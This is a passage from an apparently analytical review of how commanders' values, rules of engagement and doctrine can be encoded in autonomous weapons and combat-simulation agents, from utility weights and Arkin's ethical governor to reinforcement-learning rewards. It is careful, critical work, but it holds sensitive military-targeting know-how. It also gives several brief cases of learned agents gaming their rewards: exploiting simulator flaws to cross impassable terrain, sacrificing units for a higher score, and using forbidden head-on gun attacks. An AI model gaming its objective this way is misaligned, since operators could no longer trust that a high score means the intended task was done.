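Another objection is that the right values depend on context. If a brigade needs the bridge in the morning, a mission weight that was reckless yesterday may be reasonable today. The scope of the calculation can also change. Winter notes that Britain, Canada and other states measure military advantage across an attack or operation as a whole. He accepts this only if they count long-term civilian harm just as broadly. A program that counts a strike's contribution to winning a campaign, but counts only the deaths on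 the day, would favour attacking.

The two proposals differ on who should decide the values. Winter wants policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and officers to set them before deployment, away from the fear and confusion of battle. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to be able to tailor them. Setting the values centrally would make them more consistent and easier to scrutinise. Letting commanders tailor them would suit the operation better, but the values could then reflect the pressure to win it.

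A third objection is that numerical weights give a false sense of precision. The ratio between the Finnish commander's weights changed roughly ninefold from one method to the other, so the commander evidently didn't have an exact ratio in mind. Liebhaber and Feher heard a similar complaint from naval officers about numerical threat ratings.

The usual reply to all three objections is that commanders already make these trade-offs. DeWees and colleagues say that a pilot who attacks a missile site has judged that the expected benefit outweighs the cost, even though pilots don't calculate utilities in the cockpit. The reply is right that choosing a plan trades one outcome against another. A commander who orders the frontal attack instead of the flank attack has accepted more deaths for a better chance of success, whether or not the commander writes down a rate.

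But the reply doesn't show that commanders already have a stable rate for trading success against casualties. On the scales used earlier, ordering the frontal attack implies only that ten points of success are worth at least 12 casualties. The same commander's decisions might imply a different rate the next day, or the commander might settle each choice by comparing the plans directly. The argument is stronger for machines, because a program that ranks plans by a weighted sum always uses a rate, and it's better for the commander to be able to see and reject it.

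DeWees and colleagues also claim that a formal model of a leader's values would reflect those values better than even the most carefully written intent or rules of engagement. The Finnish results give limited support to the claim about intent. But that experiment used the weights alongside the written intent and didn't test whether they could replace it.

### Risk attitude

The formula so far counts each casualty equally, which makes it risk-neutral. It scores a certain loss of 10 soldiers the same as an even chance of losing 20 or none. Parnell and Trainor distinguish a value function, which measures how much each extra unit of an outcome is worth, from a utility function, which also reflects attitude to risk.

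A designer can represent a dislike of large losses with a score that falls faster as casualties rise, such as 1 − (L/40)², where L is the number of casualties. Ten certain casualties then score about 0.94, while an even chance of 20 or none averages 0.875. A commander with this curve would accept up to about 14 certain casualties to avoid the gamble.

Bending the scale can change which crossing wins. Suppose the frontal attack always results in 28 casualties, while the flank attack averages eight because it has a one-in-five chance of an ambush that causes 40 casualties, and otherwise has none. With m at 0.5, the straight scale favoured the flank attack by 0.725 to 0.675. With the bent scale, the frontal attack wins by 0.728 to 0.725, despite resulting in 20 more casualties on average. British doctrine tells commanders to take risks but not to gamble, and a designer would have to decide what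 that means when choosing the bend in the curve.

The bend is also hard to elicit. DeWees and colleagues list framing effects on risk preference among the known biases of human decision-makers, so officers may answer differently when the same outcome is described as soldiers saved rather than soldiers lost. The right curve may also depend on rank. A headquarters that runs hundreds of small engagements can expect good and bad luck to even out, but a commander with only one company to lose may not be able to.

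The standard weapon-target formula has no such bend, since it minimises an average. Norkin observes that this may not be good enough when the defender must hit some targets almost for certain, and adds a limit on the probability of missing each one. If each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of hitting, keeping the chance of missing a target below 1 per cent takes four interceptors. He also gives a version that leaves out asset values and maximises the probability of hitting every target, which would suit a defence where a single missile getting through is a disaster.

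### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis tests how far the inputs can change before the recommended plan changes, which partly answers the complaint about false precision. In the original crossing, the flank attack ranks first whenever the mission gets between 0.4 and 0.55 of the weight, so a commander who is sure only of that range doesn't need to choose an exact figure. When a group can't agree on weights, Parnell and Trainor record the disagreement and check whether it affects the result, which it often doesn't. Virtanen and colleagues likewise found no critical changes among the best plans when they varied the weights within small intervals.

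Changing one weight at a time can miss problems, though. A commander who wants to protect civilians might keep m at 0.5 and the straight scale but move weight from own losses to civilian harm. Once civilian harm has more than 0.375 and own losses less than 0.125, the frontal attack wins, even though it kills more civilians than the flank attack. This happens because the plans differ by only one expected civilian death, and the weight came from own losses, where the flank attack had its largest lead.

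The probabilities need the same test as the weights, because staff could easily misjudge a chance of success by 0.1. With m at 0.5 and an equal split, the flank attack leads by 0.05, so the two attacks would tie if the flank attack's chance of success were 0.6 instead of 0.7.

An advisory program can show the commander these tipping points. The designers of a system that acts alone can give it a range of acceptable weights instead of a single set. It would then act only when the same plan scores highest across the whole range. Otherwise, it would refer the decision back or, if it has lost contact, carry out a fallback the commander approved in advance.

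## Orders and rules of engagement as constraints

A weighted sum can discourage a breach of orders but can't forbid it. Suppose an armed drone supports the river crossing, and its orders forbid it to fire into the village. A programmer might express this as a penalty of 100 points for any shot that lands there. A shot with a 1 per cent chance of landing in the village then carries an average penalty of 1 point (0.01 × 100), so the program fires whenever the expected benefit is more than 1 point.

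With a larger penalty, the system needs a larger gain to justify a breach, but breaches are still not prohibited. The larger penalty also distorts other choices. If the penalty is one million points, a difference of one in 10,000 in the chance of a breach changes the expected score by 100 points. Tiny errors in the risk estimate could then outweigh everything else the commander cares about, and the drone might never fire.

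A constraint instead removes the option before the program compares scores. Designers can write it as a limit on the probability of a breach, for example:

P(breach | a) ≤ 0.005

The shot with a 1 per cent chance of a breach is now unavailable, however much it would gain. But the program treats a 0.4 per cent chance the same as a 0.1 per cent chance, so designers may want to add a small penalty that favours the safer of two permitted shots. Risk also builds up over a mission: a hundred independent shots at 0.4 per cent each give about a one in three chance of at least one breach. A limit on the risk of the whole mission would prevent this, but the program would then have to divide the allowed risk among the shots.

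Constraints also make a refusal easier to explain. In GCN's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* (2014), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz said people must be able to understand why a robot acted, beyond knowing that the action had the highest utility. A commander can check whether a village lies inside the danger area, but can do little with the fact that one plan scored 3.2 and another 2.9.

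### Formal languages for orders

Before a program can obey an order, someone has to put the order into a form it can read. From about 2001, the US Army and then several NATO countries developed battle management languages for this purpose. Headquarters trained with simulated forces, and operators had to retype the staff's orders for the simulator. A battle management language replaces free text with a fixed vocabulary and grammar. In a grammar by Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade, a task consists of a verb followed by who gives the order, who carries it out, what it affects, where, when and why. In simplified form, part of the river-crossing order might become:

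seize | battalion | A Company | far bank | by 05:00 | so that the brigade can cross

Hieb and Schade also gave commander's intent a fixed structure, with slots for purpose, key tasks and end state. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published a version for coalitions in 2014 and a successor, C2SIM, in 2020.

The river-crossing order stated no purpose, which an empty "why" slot would have exposed. But even a filled slot doesn't specify which actions serve the purpose. The simulator still needs its own routine for "seize", and "preserve the force" is still not quantified.

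### Missions with a branch for imminent violations

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California have developed a similar language for writing uncrewed vehicles' missions as finite state machines. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and rules determine which comes next. In these missions, each state is a goal, such as searching an area. A goal can end in success, failure or the imminent violation of a constraint, and the plan specifies what the vehicle does next in each case.

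In one example, an underwater vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there, searches area B, meets another vehicle and goes home. Throughout the mission, it must be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres and stay at least 1,000 metres from any it detects. If the search of area A succeeds, the vehicle takes the sample. If the search fails, it moves on to area B. If it is about to break a constraint, it skips the sample and area B and heads for the rendezvous. A plan with only success and failure branches would send the vehicle to area B in both of the last two cases.

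In *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases*, Brutzman and McGhee (2019) apply the method to a rescue. A drone launches, flies to the sailor's best known position, and searches if that position is uncertain. If an unexpected problem arises, the drone enters a final state in which it halts and waits for orders.

The original design allowed no loops, so a vehicle attempted each goal at most once. Five goals with three outcomes each allow at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences, which a tester could check one by one before launch. Twenty goals could allow about 3.5 billion. The tester could still check each of the 60 branches, but might miss a bad combination of branches that each look sensible. More recent versions allow loops if a time limit ends them.

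*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated check on the plan before launch. The check uses an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate, which reasoning software can search for errors. This one covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a vehicle qualifies for a mission only if it can carry out every goal and recognise when any constraint is about to be breached. If a plan requires a vehicle to avoid ships that its sensors can't detect, the software should reject the plan.

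According to Brutzman and colleagues, the software can prove that no possible run of a mission breaks a constraint. But the proof assumes that the vehicle can recognise an imminent breach, because whoever writes the plan enters that ability as a fact. The conditions that make a breach imminent are described outside the model, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. The software can therefore confirm that someone has declared a vehicle able to recognise a hospital ship, but not that the vehicle can recognise one.

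The ontology's logic also assumes that some facts may be missing, so if a plan leaves out its starting goal, the software may infer that an unnamed one exists instead of reporting an error. The researchers are exploring another checking language to avoid such inferences.

### Tests at sea and in simulation

The sea trials began in the 1990s with Phoenix, an uncrewed submarine about six feet long, which was tested in a tank and then in Monterey Bay. Its software worked out each mission from a set of rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the plans had no branches for failure and no ethical constraints. A larger submarine, Aries, later carried out missions in the bay using plans that had branches for success and failure.

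Neither submarine had the branch for imminent violations, because the researchers hadn't yet thought of it. They tested it in simulation, first with a person typing in how each goal ended, and also in COMBATXXI, a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use for analysis. Brutzman and colleagues list tested operational maturity as an advantage of their approach. The sea trials support that claim for the general architecture, but not for the part that enforces constraints.

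*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report for the arms manufacturer Raytheon, develops four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty: rescuing a sailor, tracking a lifeboat, fighting off pirates, and responding after an enemy makes a hospital ship emit a warship's electronic signals. In one version of the hospital-ship scenario, a robot swarm reacts at once and attacks a friendly or neutral ship, which the report calls a war crime. In the other, a person must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force, which prevents the mistake.

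The second version doesn't rely on the robots detecting the deception. But it would give a real warship the same delay, and if jamming cut the radio link, the robots couldn't get permission to fire at all. The scenario also provides only limited evidence about deception in general, because the people who wrote the constraints already knew the trick. The Naval Postgraduate School's web page *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* uses simulation playback as its demonstration. An opponent free to invent new tricks would be a harder test.

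### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Army Research Office, built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works in this order:

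1. Turn sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. Block the attack if it breaks any prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement.
3. Block it unless at least one rule of engagement requires force.
4. Search the available weapons and release points for a combination that destroys the target with the least collateral damage.
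5. Block the attack if the remaining damage is too high for the importance of the target.

In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside an approved attack zone. The software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, but the blast could still have killed the people in the taxi.

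The governor allowed the second attack because it combined firm prohibitions with a trade-off. For the last step, Arkin's team used a table that compared the military necessity of a target, from 1 to 5, with the expected collateral damage. The table allowed no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, and a high amount at level 5. The person who assigns the level therefore controls much of the outcome, as does the person who sets the weights in a utility function. The weapon data and the table were hypothetical, and the design assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately and report its confidence.

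Later researchers put the constraints elsewhere. The Naval Postgraduate School group expected separate ethics modules to cause second-guessing, so it put the constraints in the mission orders that a commander approves instead. Lawyers and computer scientists in the Netherlands spread them through the whole process of choosing a target.

### Targeting law as program modules

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) presents a framework based on the NATO and American targeting cycle, in which a commander analyses the goals, analyses possible targets, compares weapons, assigns them, carries out the attack and assesses the result. Kwik and colleagues worked out which legal tests belong to each step and what information each test needs, then arranged the tests as modules of a hypothetical program.

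The first group of modules lists the possible attacks, predicts the probabilities of their results, and estimates the military advantage and civilian harm of each attack. A second group removes any attack that breaks a weapons treaty, falls short of the commander's goals or fails one of three tests on civilian harm. The last module ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

One of the three tests, proportionality, compares advantage with harm. In the framework's notation, an attack passes if:

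IH / MA ≤ p

IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the expected military advantage, and p is the point beyond which the harm becomes excessive. Kwik and colleagues give no value for p, and the legal standard doesn't supply one.

Another test requires commanders to minimise harm. The framework expresses this by selecting the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, but a program that applies this rule literally can reject every attack. Suppose attack A has an advantage of 10 and harm of 2, while attack B has an advantage of 1 and harm of 0.1. Only B passes, because its ratio is lower. If the commander's goals require an advantage of at least 5, B then fails the goals test and the program has no attacks left, even though A might be lawful and useful. Comparing only the attacks that meet the goals would fix this case.

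Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit, so that people can see which test an attack failed. They are willing to use less transparent methods, such as neural networks, to estimate advantage and harm. They justify this by saying that the law sets no rigid standards for how commanders make these estimates. Human annotators would rate possible results, and a network would learn to predict their ratings.

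But this puts the most disputed judgements into the part of the system that is hardest to inspect. An attack with an advantage of 10, a true harm of 6 and a limit p of 0.5 should fail the legal test. If the network estimates the harm at 4, the attack passes, and the record shows that the test was completed correctly.

Kwik and colleagues call the framework deliberately optimistic and make no claim about how to build the modules or whether all of them are feasible. They concede that some functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, may remain very difficult, but expect others, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, to be feasible soon. They do not work through a targeting scenario, and they leave technical and legal verification to future work. They identify the tests an autonomous targeting system would need to pass but offer no evidence yet that one could pass them.

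### Where rules break

American standing rules of engagement allow forces to defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A sensor can measure a boat's speed and course but not its crew's intent. A programmer might substitute a measurable test, such as whether the boat comes within 500 metres at more than 20 knots and ignores two warnings. That test would wrongly flag a frightened fisherman with a broken radio and miss an attacker drifting in on the current. A human sentry can make the same mistakes but can also notice evidence the test leaves out, such as children filling the boat.

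Even for a simpler category, such as "civilian", the program can only estimate a probability. Arkin's design therefore used a confidence threshold for each category, which people set before the mission. If the threshold for "combatant" is 95 per cent and the system's confidence is accurate, up to one in 20 of the people it identifies as combatants will not be combatants. In practice, this turns an apparently absolute prohibition on attacking civilians into a prohibition on attacking anyone below the threshold, with a tolerated error rate.

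Rules can also conflict. At the river crossing, enemy engineers might start placing explosives on the bridge, right beside the village. The drone may hit the village if it fires, but the force may lose the bridge if it doesn't. Arkin's governor would hold fire, because it checks prohibitions before obligations. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already settled competing priorities. They note that another method, answer set programming, can reason about such conflicts, but suspect its detail would make it harder for commanders to follow.

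When every option breaks a rule, the program needs a fallback. Waiting for orders is reasonable for a drone searching for a sailor, but a vehicle that stops on a bridge blocks the crossing and is an easy target. Designers can instead rank the constraints and let the program break the least important one. They must then decide whether a small breach of an important constraint is worse than a large breach of a minor one, which brings back the trade-offs that the constraints were supposed to exclude.

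Conflicts between rules become harder to find as the number of rules grows. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, recall that the rule-based systems of the 1980s became unmaintainable as developers added rules to cover real-world detail, because the rules often interacted unpredictably. They use this history to argue for machine learning and don't measure the problem. Twenty rules contain 190 pairs that could conflict, while a thousand contain almost half a million, and conflicts can also involve three or more rules.

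An undetected contradiction in the rules can be worse than a gap, because in classical logic a program can derive any conclusion from two contradictory rules, including that an attack is both forbidden and allowed. The Naval Postgraduate School group gave up deriving missions from general rules partly because they couldn't prove such a rule set correct. Their state machines avoid the problem by spelling out each mission in full, but someone has to write a new plan for every mission and foresee what might go wrong.

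### Constraints around a system that chooses by other means

Most of these difficulties are worst when the rules have to produce the decision. Rules can instead be used only to limit the actions that a utility function, a trained neural network or a human operator proposes. The rule base can then be much smaller, because it only has to check whether a proposed shot falls inside a forbidden area, comes after a cut-off time or lacks human authorisation, not work out the best way across the river. A program can usually check such conditions more reliably than it can judge hostile intent.

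Arkin designed his governor to work with different kinds of control software. The Naval Postgraduate School group likewise accepts AI methods for individual tasks such as searching an area, provided the state machine covers success, failure and imminent violation. If the search software gets stuck, the task counts as failed once a time limit expires, and the mission continues along a planned branch.

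The boundary is only as reliable as the information it uses. If the planner and the checker share a map that puts the village in the wrong place, both will approve the same bad shot. A separate sensor or a second map source would reduce this risk.

An optimising planner will also go right up to a boundary if the best option is there. If the rule forbids shots within 500 metres of the village and the best shot lands at 501 metres, the planner will choose it. A human gunner who knew why the rule existed would probably leave more room. The designers therefore have to set a distance with enough margin to cover errors in the weapon, the map and the drone's position.

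## Rewards and learned policies in combat simulations

Reinforcement learning spares people from writing down how a program should choose, which they have to do with a utility function or a set of constraints. They write down only how to score the program, and it works out a way of choosing, called a policy, by trial and error. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes this process as a loop. The program, called an agent, observes the state of a simulated battle and takes an action, and the simulator returns a new state and a reward, which can be negative. Over many battles, the agent adjusts its policy to raise its total reward.

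An agent commanding a company at the river crossing would start by moving it almost at random. Occasionally the company would reach the far bank by chance and earn points, and the training algorithm would make the moves that led there slightly more likely. After thousands of battles, the agent might get the company across reliably without anyone having programmed a method for crossing.

Designers can introduce doctrine into this process in four ways. They can build it into the reward by giving points for meeting doctrinal priorities. They can start the units where a doctrinal plan would place them. They can script the opening moves and let the agent take over when the fighting starts. Or they can train the agent to imitate officers' recorded decisions. Starting positions and scripted openings leave the agent's objective unchanged, but they affect which tactics it is likely to discover.

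### Points for crossing a river

In TigerClaw, a US Army scenario, a Blue brigade must cross a dry river bed with few crossing points, defeat a defending Red force and take ground beyond it. Goecks and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory trained agents to command Blue in two simulators, with a different reward in each.

The first simulator was the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, with its units modified to resemble tanks, infantry and artillery. The agent gained 10 points when Blue crossed the river bed and lost 10 when Blue retreated over it. It also gained 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each Blue unit destroyed.

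The penalty for retreating stops the agent from collecting points by crossing back and forth. The reward values also set trade-offs, as utility weights do, and a commander might disagree with them. A retreat that saves one unit scores no better than staying and losing it, and an infantry unit counts as much as a tank unit.

After training in 8,000 simulated battles, the agent fought 100 test battles, and a human player fought ten. The agent scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer units.

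The second simulator was OpSim, a military planning tool. The agent gained 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and lost 1 point when one of its own was destroyed, with half a point gained or lost for damage. It also lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between a unit and its goal. Goecks and colleagues compared the agent with a rule-based commander that military experts had built from doctrine. Over 100 test battles, average Blue losses were about 4 under the rule-based commander and 0.4 under the agent, while Red losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent had learned to fight with its tank and mechanised infantry companies and keep its vulnerable units out of the battle.

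Goecks and colleagues conclude that learned agents can significantly outperform both human and doctrine-based baselines. The evidence for the human comparison is thin, because only one player was tested, over ten battles, and the scores were close. The agent's lead over the doctrine-based baseline in OpSim is much larger, but the agent had trained on 212,000 simulated battles of the same scenario. A rule-based commander has no such training, and its rules may have to work in many other battles. Goecks and colleagues recommend varying the terrain and forces during training so that agents learn more general policies.

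OpSim's distance penalty deducts 0.1 points per step for a unit 10 kilometres from its goal, so ten steps of delay at that distance reduce the agent's score as much as losing a unit. Designers often add a term like this just to encourage agents to move, but it also determines how many losses the agent will accept to arrive sooner.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward is misspecified if an agent can score well without doing what its designers wanted. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from Airbus and the German armed forces, gives a simple example. Units that earn points only for eliminating enemies may neglect their objectives and their own casualties.

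Rewards can also omit technical factors. Simulated pilots must behave realistically to serve as allies and opponents in air-combat training, but *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (2015) reports that earlier rewards for such agents had ignored a missile's probability of kill. If a reward counts only hits, an agent that gets a lucky hit from a poor position, with a 20 per cent chance of success, receives a higher reward than one that misses from a good position, with an 80 per cent chance. Luck evens out over enough shots, but until then the agent may learn to prefer the poor position.

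Sometimes the fault lies in the simulator. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that their agent drove armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable. They warn that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone examines what the trained agent does. They also say that an agent that searches for loopholes can help engineers find and fix them.

In work by Goecks and colleagues, agents also sacrificed units for a higher final score, which a human commander might not accept. The team penalised losses to discourage this, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals.

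Designers may also leave something out deliberately. Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* uses reinforcement learning to encode expert rules on proportionality and classify possible attacks. One version counts psychological harm as part of collateral damage and another does not. An agent trained on the second version cannot learn that psychological harm matters. The designer therefore has to settle the legal question of which harms count before training begins.

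In 2020 DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials raised a different problem, which was whether an agent should follow rules that humans wrote for practice. Eight companies built agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. Heron's agent relied heavily on close-range, head-on gun attacks, which pilots' training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide.

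Designers who want to encode air-combat doctrine have to decide what each rule is for. If a rule's only purpose is to keep pilots alive in training exercises, an uncrewed fighter in a war might reasonably ignore it, and an agent that breaks it may have found a useful tactic. But a simulated collision destroys nothing, so an agent may learn to take more risk than a force would accept with real aircraft. An agent's five wins over one pilot are good evidence that it flies precisely in that simulator, but little evidence of how it would perform in air combat with missiles, several aircraft on each side and unreliable sensors.

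DARPA and the US Air Force later moved from simulators to real aircraft. In September 2023 they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 controlled by AI software, against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The X-62A carried safety pilots. The flights showed that such software could control a real fighter in a close engagement. They did not show whether its tactics were better than a pilot's, because the agencies did not announce which side won.

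Designers can also prevent unwanted tactics by limiting the available actions. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics* (Bromley, 2024) restricted a learning agent to actions that a human pilot could be expected to carry out. This suits research into tactics for pilots, but the same limits could make an uncrewed aircraft needlessly predictable or slow.

Even a reward that perfectly describes winning may not suit the agent's purpose. *Model Representation Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Opponent Development in Combat Games* points out that developers usually train agents to play a game as a human player would, whereas an opponent in a training simulation should support what the trainee needs to learn. A trainee who loses every battle to an agent that exploits flaws in the simulator may learn nothing useful about a real enemy.

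### How far ahead the agent looks

Training algorithms usually give less weight to rewards that arrive later. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. If rₖ is the reward after k steps, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of:

G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count in the agent's objective, from almost nothing beyond the next reward when γ is close to 0 to nearly full weight for distant rewards when it is close to 1.

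Suppose a company can attack at once and earn 10 points after one step, or wait for two other companies and earn 16 points after six steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, attacking at once is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 and waiting is worth 16 × 0.9⁶ = 8.5, so the agent attacks. With a factor of 0.99, the values are 9.9 and 15.1, so it waits. The agent switches from attacking to waiting at a factor of about 0.91.

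Boron and Darken, at the Naval Postgraduate School, found a link between the discount factor and the principles of war in small simulated attacks. Their agents moved identical units across a grid against a stationary defender whose position they knew. The simulator calculated losses with Lanchester models, equations that relate each side's losses to the other's strength. According to Goecks and colleagues, changing the discount factor could make the learned behaviour follow different principles, such as mass or "force", which probably means economy of force. Waiting to attack together resembles mass, the principle of concentrating combat power at the decisive place and time.

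Changing the discount factor lets designers adjust an agent's style without rewriting its reward, but the factor applies to everything in the reward. With a factor of 0.99, a casualty 100 steps in the future counts about 37 per cent as much as a casualty now, which few commanders would endorse as a principle. The effect also depends on how much time a step represents. If engineers shorten the step from a minute to ten seconds and keep the same factor, the agent becomes much more short-sighted.

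A discount factor can also undermine a reward that looks sensible. If a kill earns 10 points and a victory earns 200, a factor of 0.9 makes a victory 30 steps away worth only 8.5 points, less than an immediate kill. With a factor of 0.99, the same victory is worth 148. Engineers often choose the factor to make training work well, so officers may never be asked to approve a setting that affects tactics.

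### Priorities that a commander can change

An agent trained on a fixed reward has fixed priorities, but a commander's priorities may change during an operation. Möbius and colleagues tried to train a single agent to follow different priorities. Their agent leads a battalion of up to ten companies in a turn-based simulation. The operator selects a priority expressed in words, such as attacking as quickly as possible or taking as few losses as possible. Each priority has its own reward. During training, the researchers give the agent random combinations of priorities and the matching rewards, so that it learns to associate the words with different behaviour.

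The same trained policy moved the companies differently under the two priorities. The agent trained on three priorities learned more slowly at first than an agent trained on one, but later benefited from having explored more tactics. Möbius and colleagues observe that minimising losses is the better strategy in most cases, although the operator can prioritise speed.

Möbius and colleagues show that an operator can switch between objectives, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. They don't measure whether the agent follows doctrine, and they describe the work as a foundation for future agents that uphold doctrine and rules. The operator can also choose only objectives for which someone has already written a reward. An order to keep a bridge usable would have little effect on the agent unless its training had included bridges.

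For fixed boundaries such as no-go areas, Möbius and colleagues suggest changing the simulation to intervene more firmly in the agent's behaviour, rather than relying on rewards. They also block invalid orders, such as commands to destroyed units. They stress that the hand-written rules that carry out the agent's orders need expert knowledge and strongly affect the agent's quality. Some of the doctrine in such a system may therefore be in the code that executes "attack" or "move", which the reward can't change.

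### Starting positions and a scripted opening

An agent cannot learn from even a well-chosen reward if it never finds the actions that earn it. Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, tested whether doctrine could guide the search for those actions. They used the envelopment, a manoeuvre in which part of the force attacks from the front to hold the enemy's attention while the rest moves around to strike from the side or rear.

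Eight simulated soldiers on each side fought on a modified StarCraft II map. Two hills blocked movement and fire, and sensors warned the enemy of an approach. The game's built-in software controlled the enemy. The learning side earned 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 more for killing all eight, so a complete victory was worth 280. It lost no points for its own casualties. A battle ended after 120 steps if neither side had won.

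The researchers compared four ways of training, with ten separately trained models for each and a million steps of practice per model. They report these averages at the end of training:

| Method | Use of doctrine | Enemy's information after a sensor is tripped | Win rate | Own losses (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | None: all eight start together | Only the team that tripped it | 0.70 | 2.37 |
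| Starting positions | Two teams start apart, as for an envelopment | Only the team that tripped it | 0.91 | 2.12 |
| Scripted opening | Two teams start apart and follow a scripted approach | Only the team that tripped it | 0.93 | 2.80 |
| Starting positions, better-informed enemy | Two teams start apart, as for an envelopment | Both teams | 1.00 | 1.76 |

Learning alone produced seven models that won reliably and three that did nothing. The three idle models took almost no casualties, so the method's average understates the losses of the models that fought. If the idle models lost nobody, the other seven lost about 3.4 soldiers each, more than the average for any method that used doctrine.

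The idle models probably didn't explore enough. The enemy came out to fight only when someone tripped a sensor, so a team that hung back would see few kills and have little to learn from. Caution can't explain the idleness, because the reward didn't penalise losses. An attack that killed two enemies and then failed would have earned 20 points, while staying put earned nothing.

Starting the teams apart seems to have helped, but it is uncertain how much. If learning alone and the best method were equally reliable, chance would still produce a split as uneven as seven successes to ten about one time in five. The experiment also can't show whether any benefit came from doctrine or from dividing the force. The researchers modified the map to suit an envelopment and didn't test two teams starting apart in positions with no basis in doctrine.

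The best method also differed from the others in that the enemy learned about both teams when either one tripped a sensor. All ten models won, although one would expect this to make the battle harder. The fair comparison is with the other method that used only starting positions, which averaged 0.91. Both methods contained the same amount of doctrine, so doctrine can't explain the difference between them.

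More scripting didn't clearly help either. When the enemy had the same information in both cases, agents with the scripted opening won 93% of their battles, compared with 91% for agents given only starting positions, but they lost more soldiers on average. Basak and colleagues suggest that the script led the agents to explore a different part of the map, which may explain why casualties varied more between models. They lacked the resources to test the script against the better-informed enemy, but predict that it would have done better there than in the fog of war.

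They had hoped that doctrine would shorten the search. It may have made success more likely in this experiment, but among the models that succeeded, those that learned alone reached their full win rate soonest. Models with separate starting positions took about 500,000 steps against the better-informed enemy and 700,000 against the other, while those with the scripted opening took about 600,000.

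The researchers also watched recordings of the best models. With separate starting positions, one team advanced, tripped a sensor and fell back, drawing the enemy past a hill where the other team waited in ambush. All ten models facing the better-informed enemy learned this tactic. It is a recognisable military manoeuvre, but the starting positions were taken from a different one, an envelopment. Only the scripted opening led to an attack from behind while the first team held the enemy's attention. Starting positions alone may not be enough to produce the particular manoeuvre a commander wants.

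Basak and colleagues say that learning alone produced no useful coordinated behaviour of military relevance. This seems slightly harsh, since their best model advanced, retreated and split up to draw the enemy into concentrated fire, much like a feigned retreat. But only one of the ten models learned this tactic, which relied on the order in which the game's software chose targets and might fail against an enemy that chose them differently.

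To test doctrine without learning, the researchers scripted the envelopment and let the game's software do the shooting. With full information about the enemy and no limit on weapon range, this approach won every battle, though with more casualties than the best learned models. With the same limits on sight and range as the learning agents, it performed worst of all. The limited version is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that the value of the manoeuvre depended heavily on how well the soldiers fought once they arrived.

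### Target priorities on a larger map

In *Doctrine Informed Maneuver in a Large Starcraft2 Environment* (2023), Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory returned to TigerClaw with scripted strategies instead of learned ones. They gave each side 16 units. Doctrine calls for an attacker to have three times the defender's combat power, so Blue attacked at a serious disadvantage. They varied only how Blue chose its targets.

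In the simplest strategy, each Blue unit attacked the nearest enemy. In others, all Blue units followed the same priority list, with either helicopters or artillery at the top. In a third group, Blue's helicopters and ground units had different lists. In the best strategy, which came from this third group, Blue's helicopters attacked enemy helicopters first and artillery second, while its ground units attacked tanks and mechanised infantry. When every Blue unit put helicopters first, Blue won just as often but lost more units. Sending Blue's helicopters after artillery first gave worse results.

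This ranking applies to one game and one enemy force, which was strong in helicopters and artillery. An enemy with good air defences could reverse it. The study still shows that doctrine such as "suppress the enemy's most dangerous weapons" leaves important choices open, because two reasonable readings of "most dangerous" led to different results.

Basak and colleagues describe this as an environment where learning algorithms fail to learn any useful strategy. However, Goecks and colleagues' agent matched a human player in an earlier StarCraft II version of TigerClaw. The findings may both be right, since the forces and the enemy's behaviour differed between the two studies. But the contrast suggests that success in one version of a scenario is weak evidence of success in another. As a next step, Basak and colleagues propose giving the target priorities to a learning agent as guidance, which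 they hadn't yet tested.

### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, designers record what experts do in many situations and train a network to predict the expert's action, so they do not need to write a reward. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, on hundreds of thousands of expert games and then improved it through reinforcement learning. Few armies have comparable records for a brigade attack, because exercises are expensive, real battles are rare, and the records often show where units went but not what the commander knew at the time.

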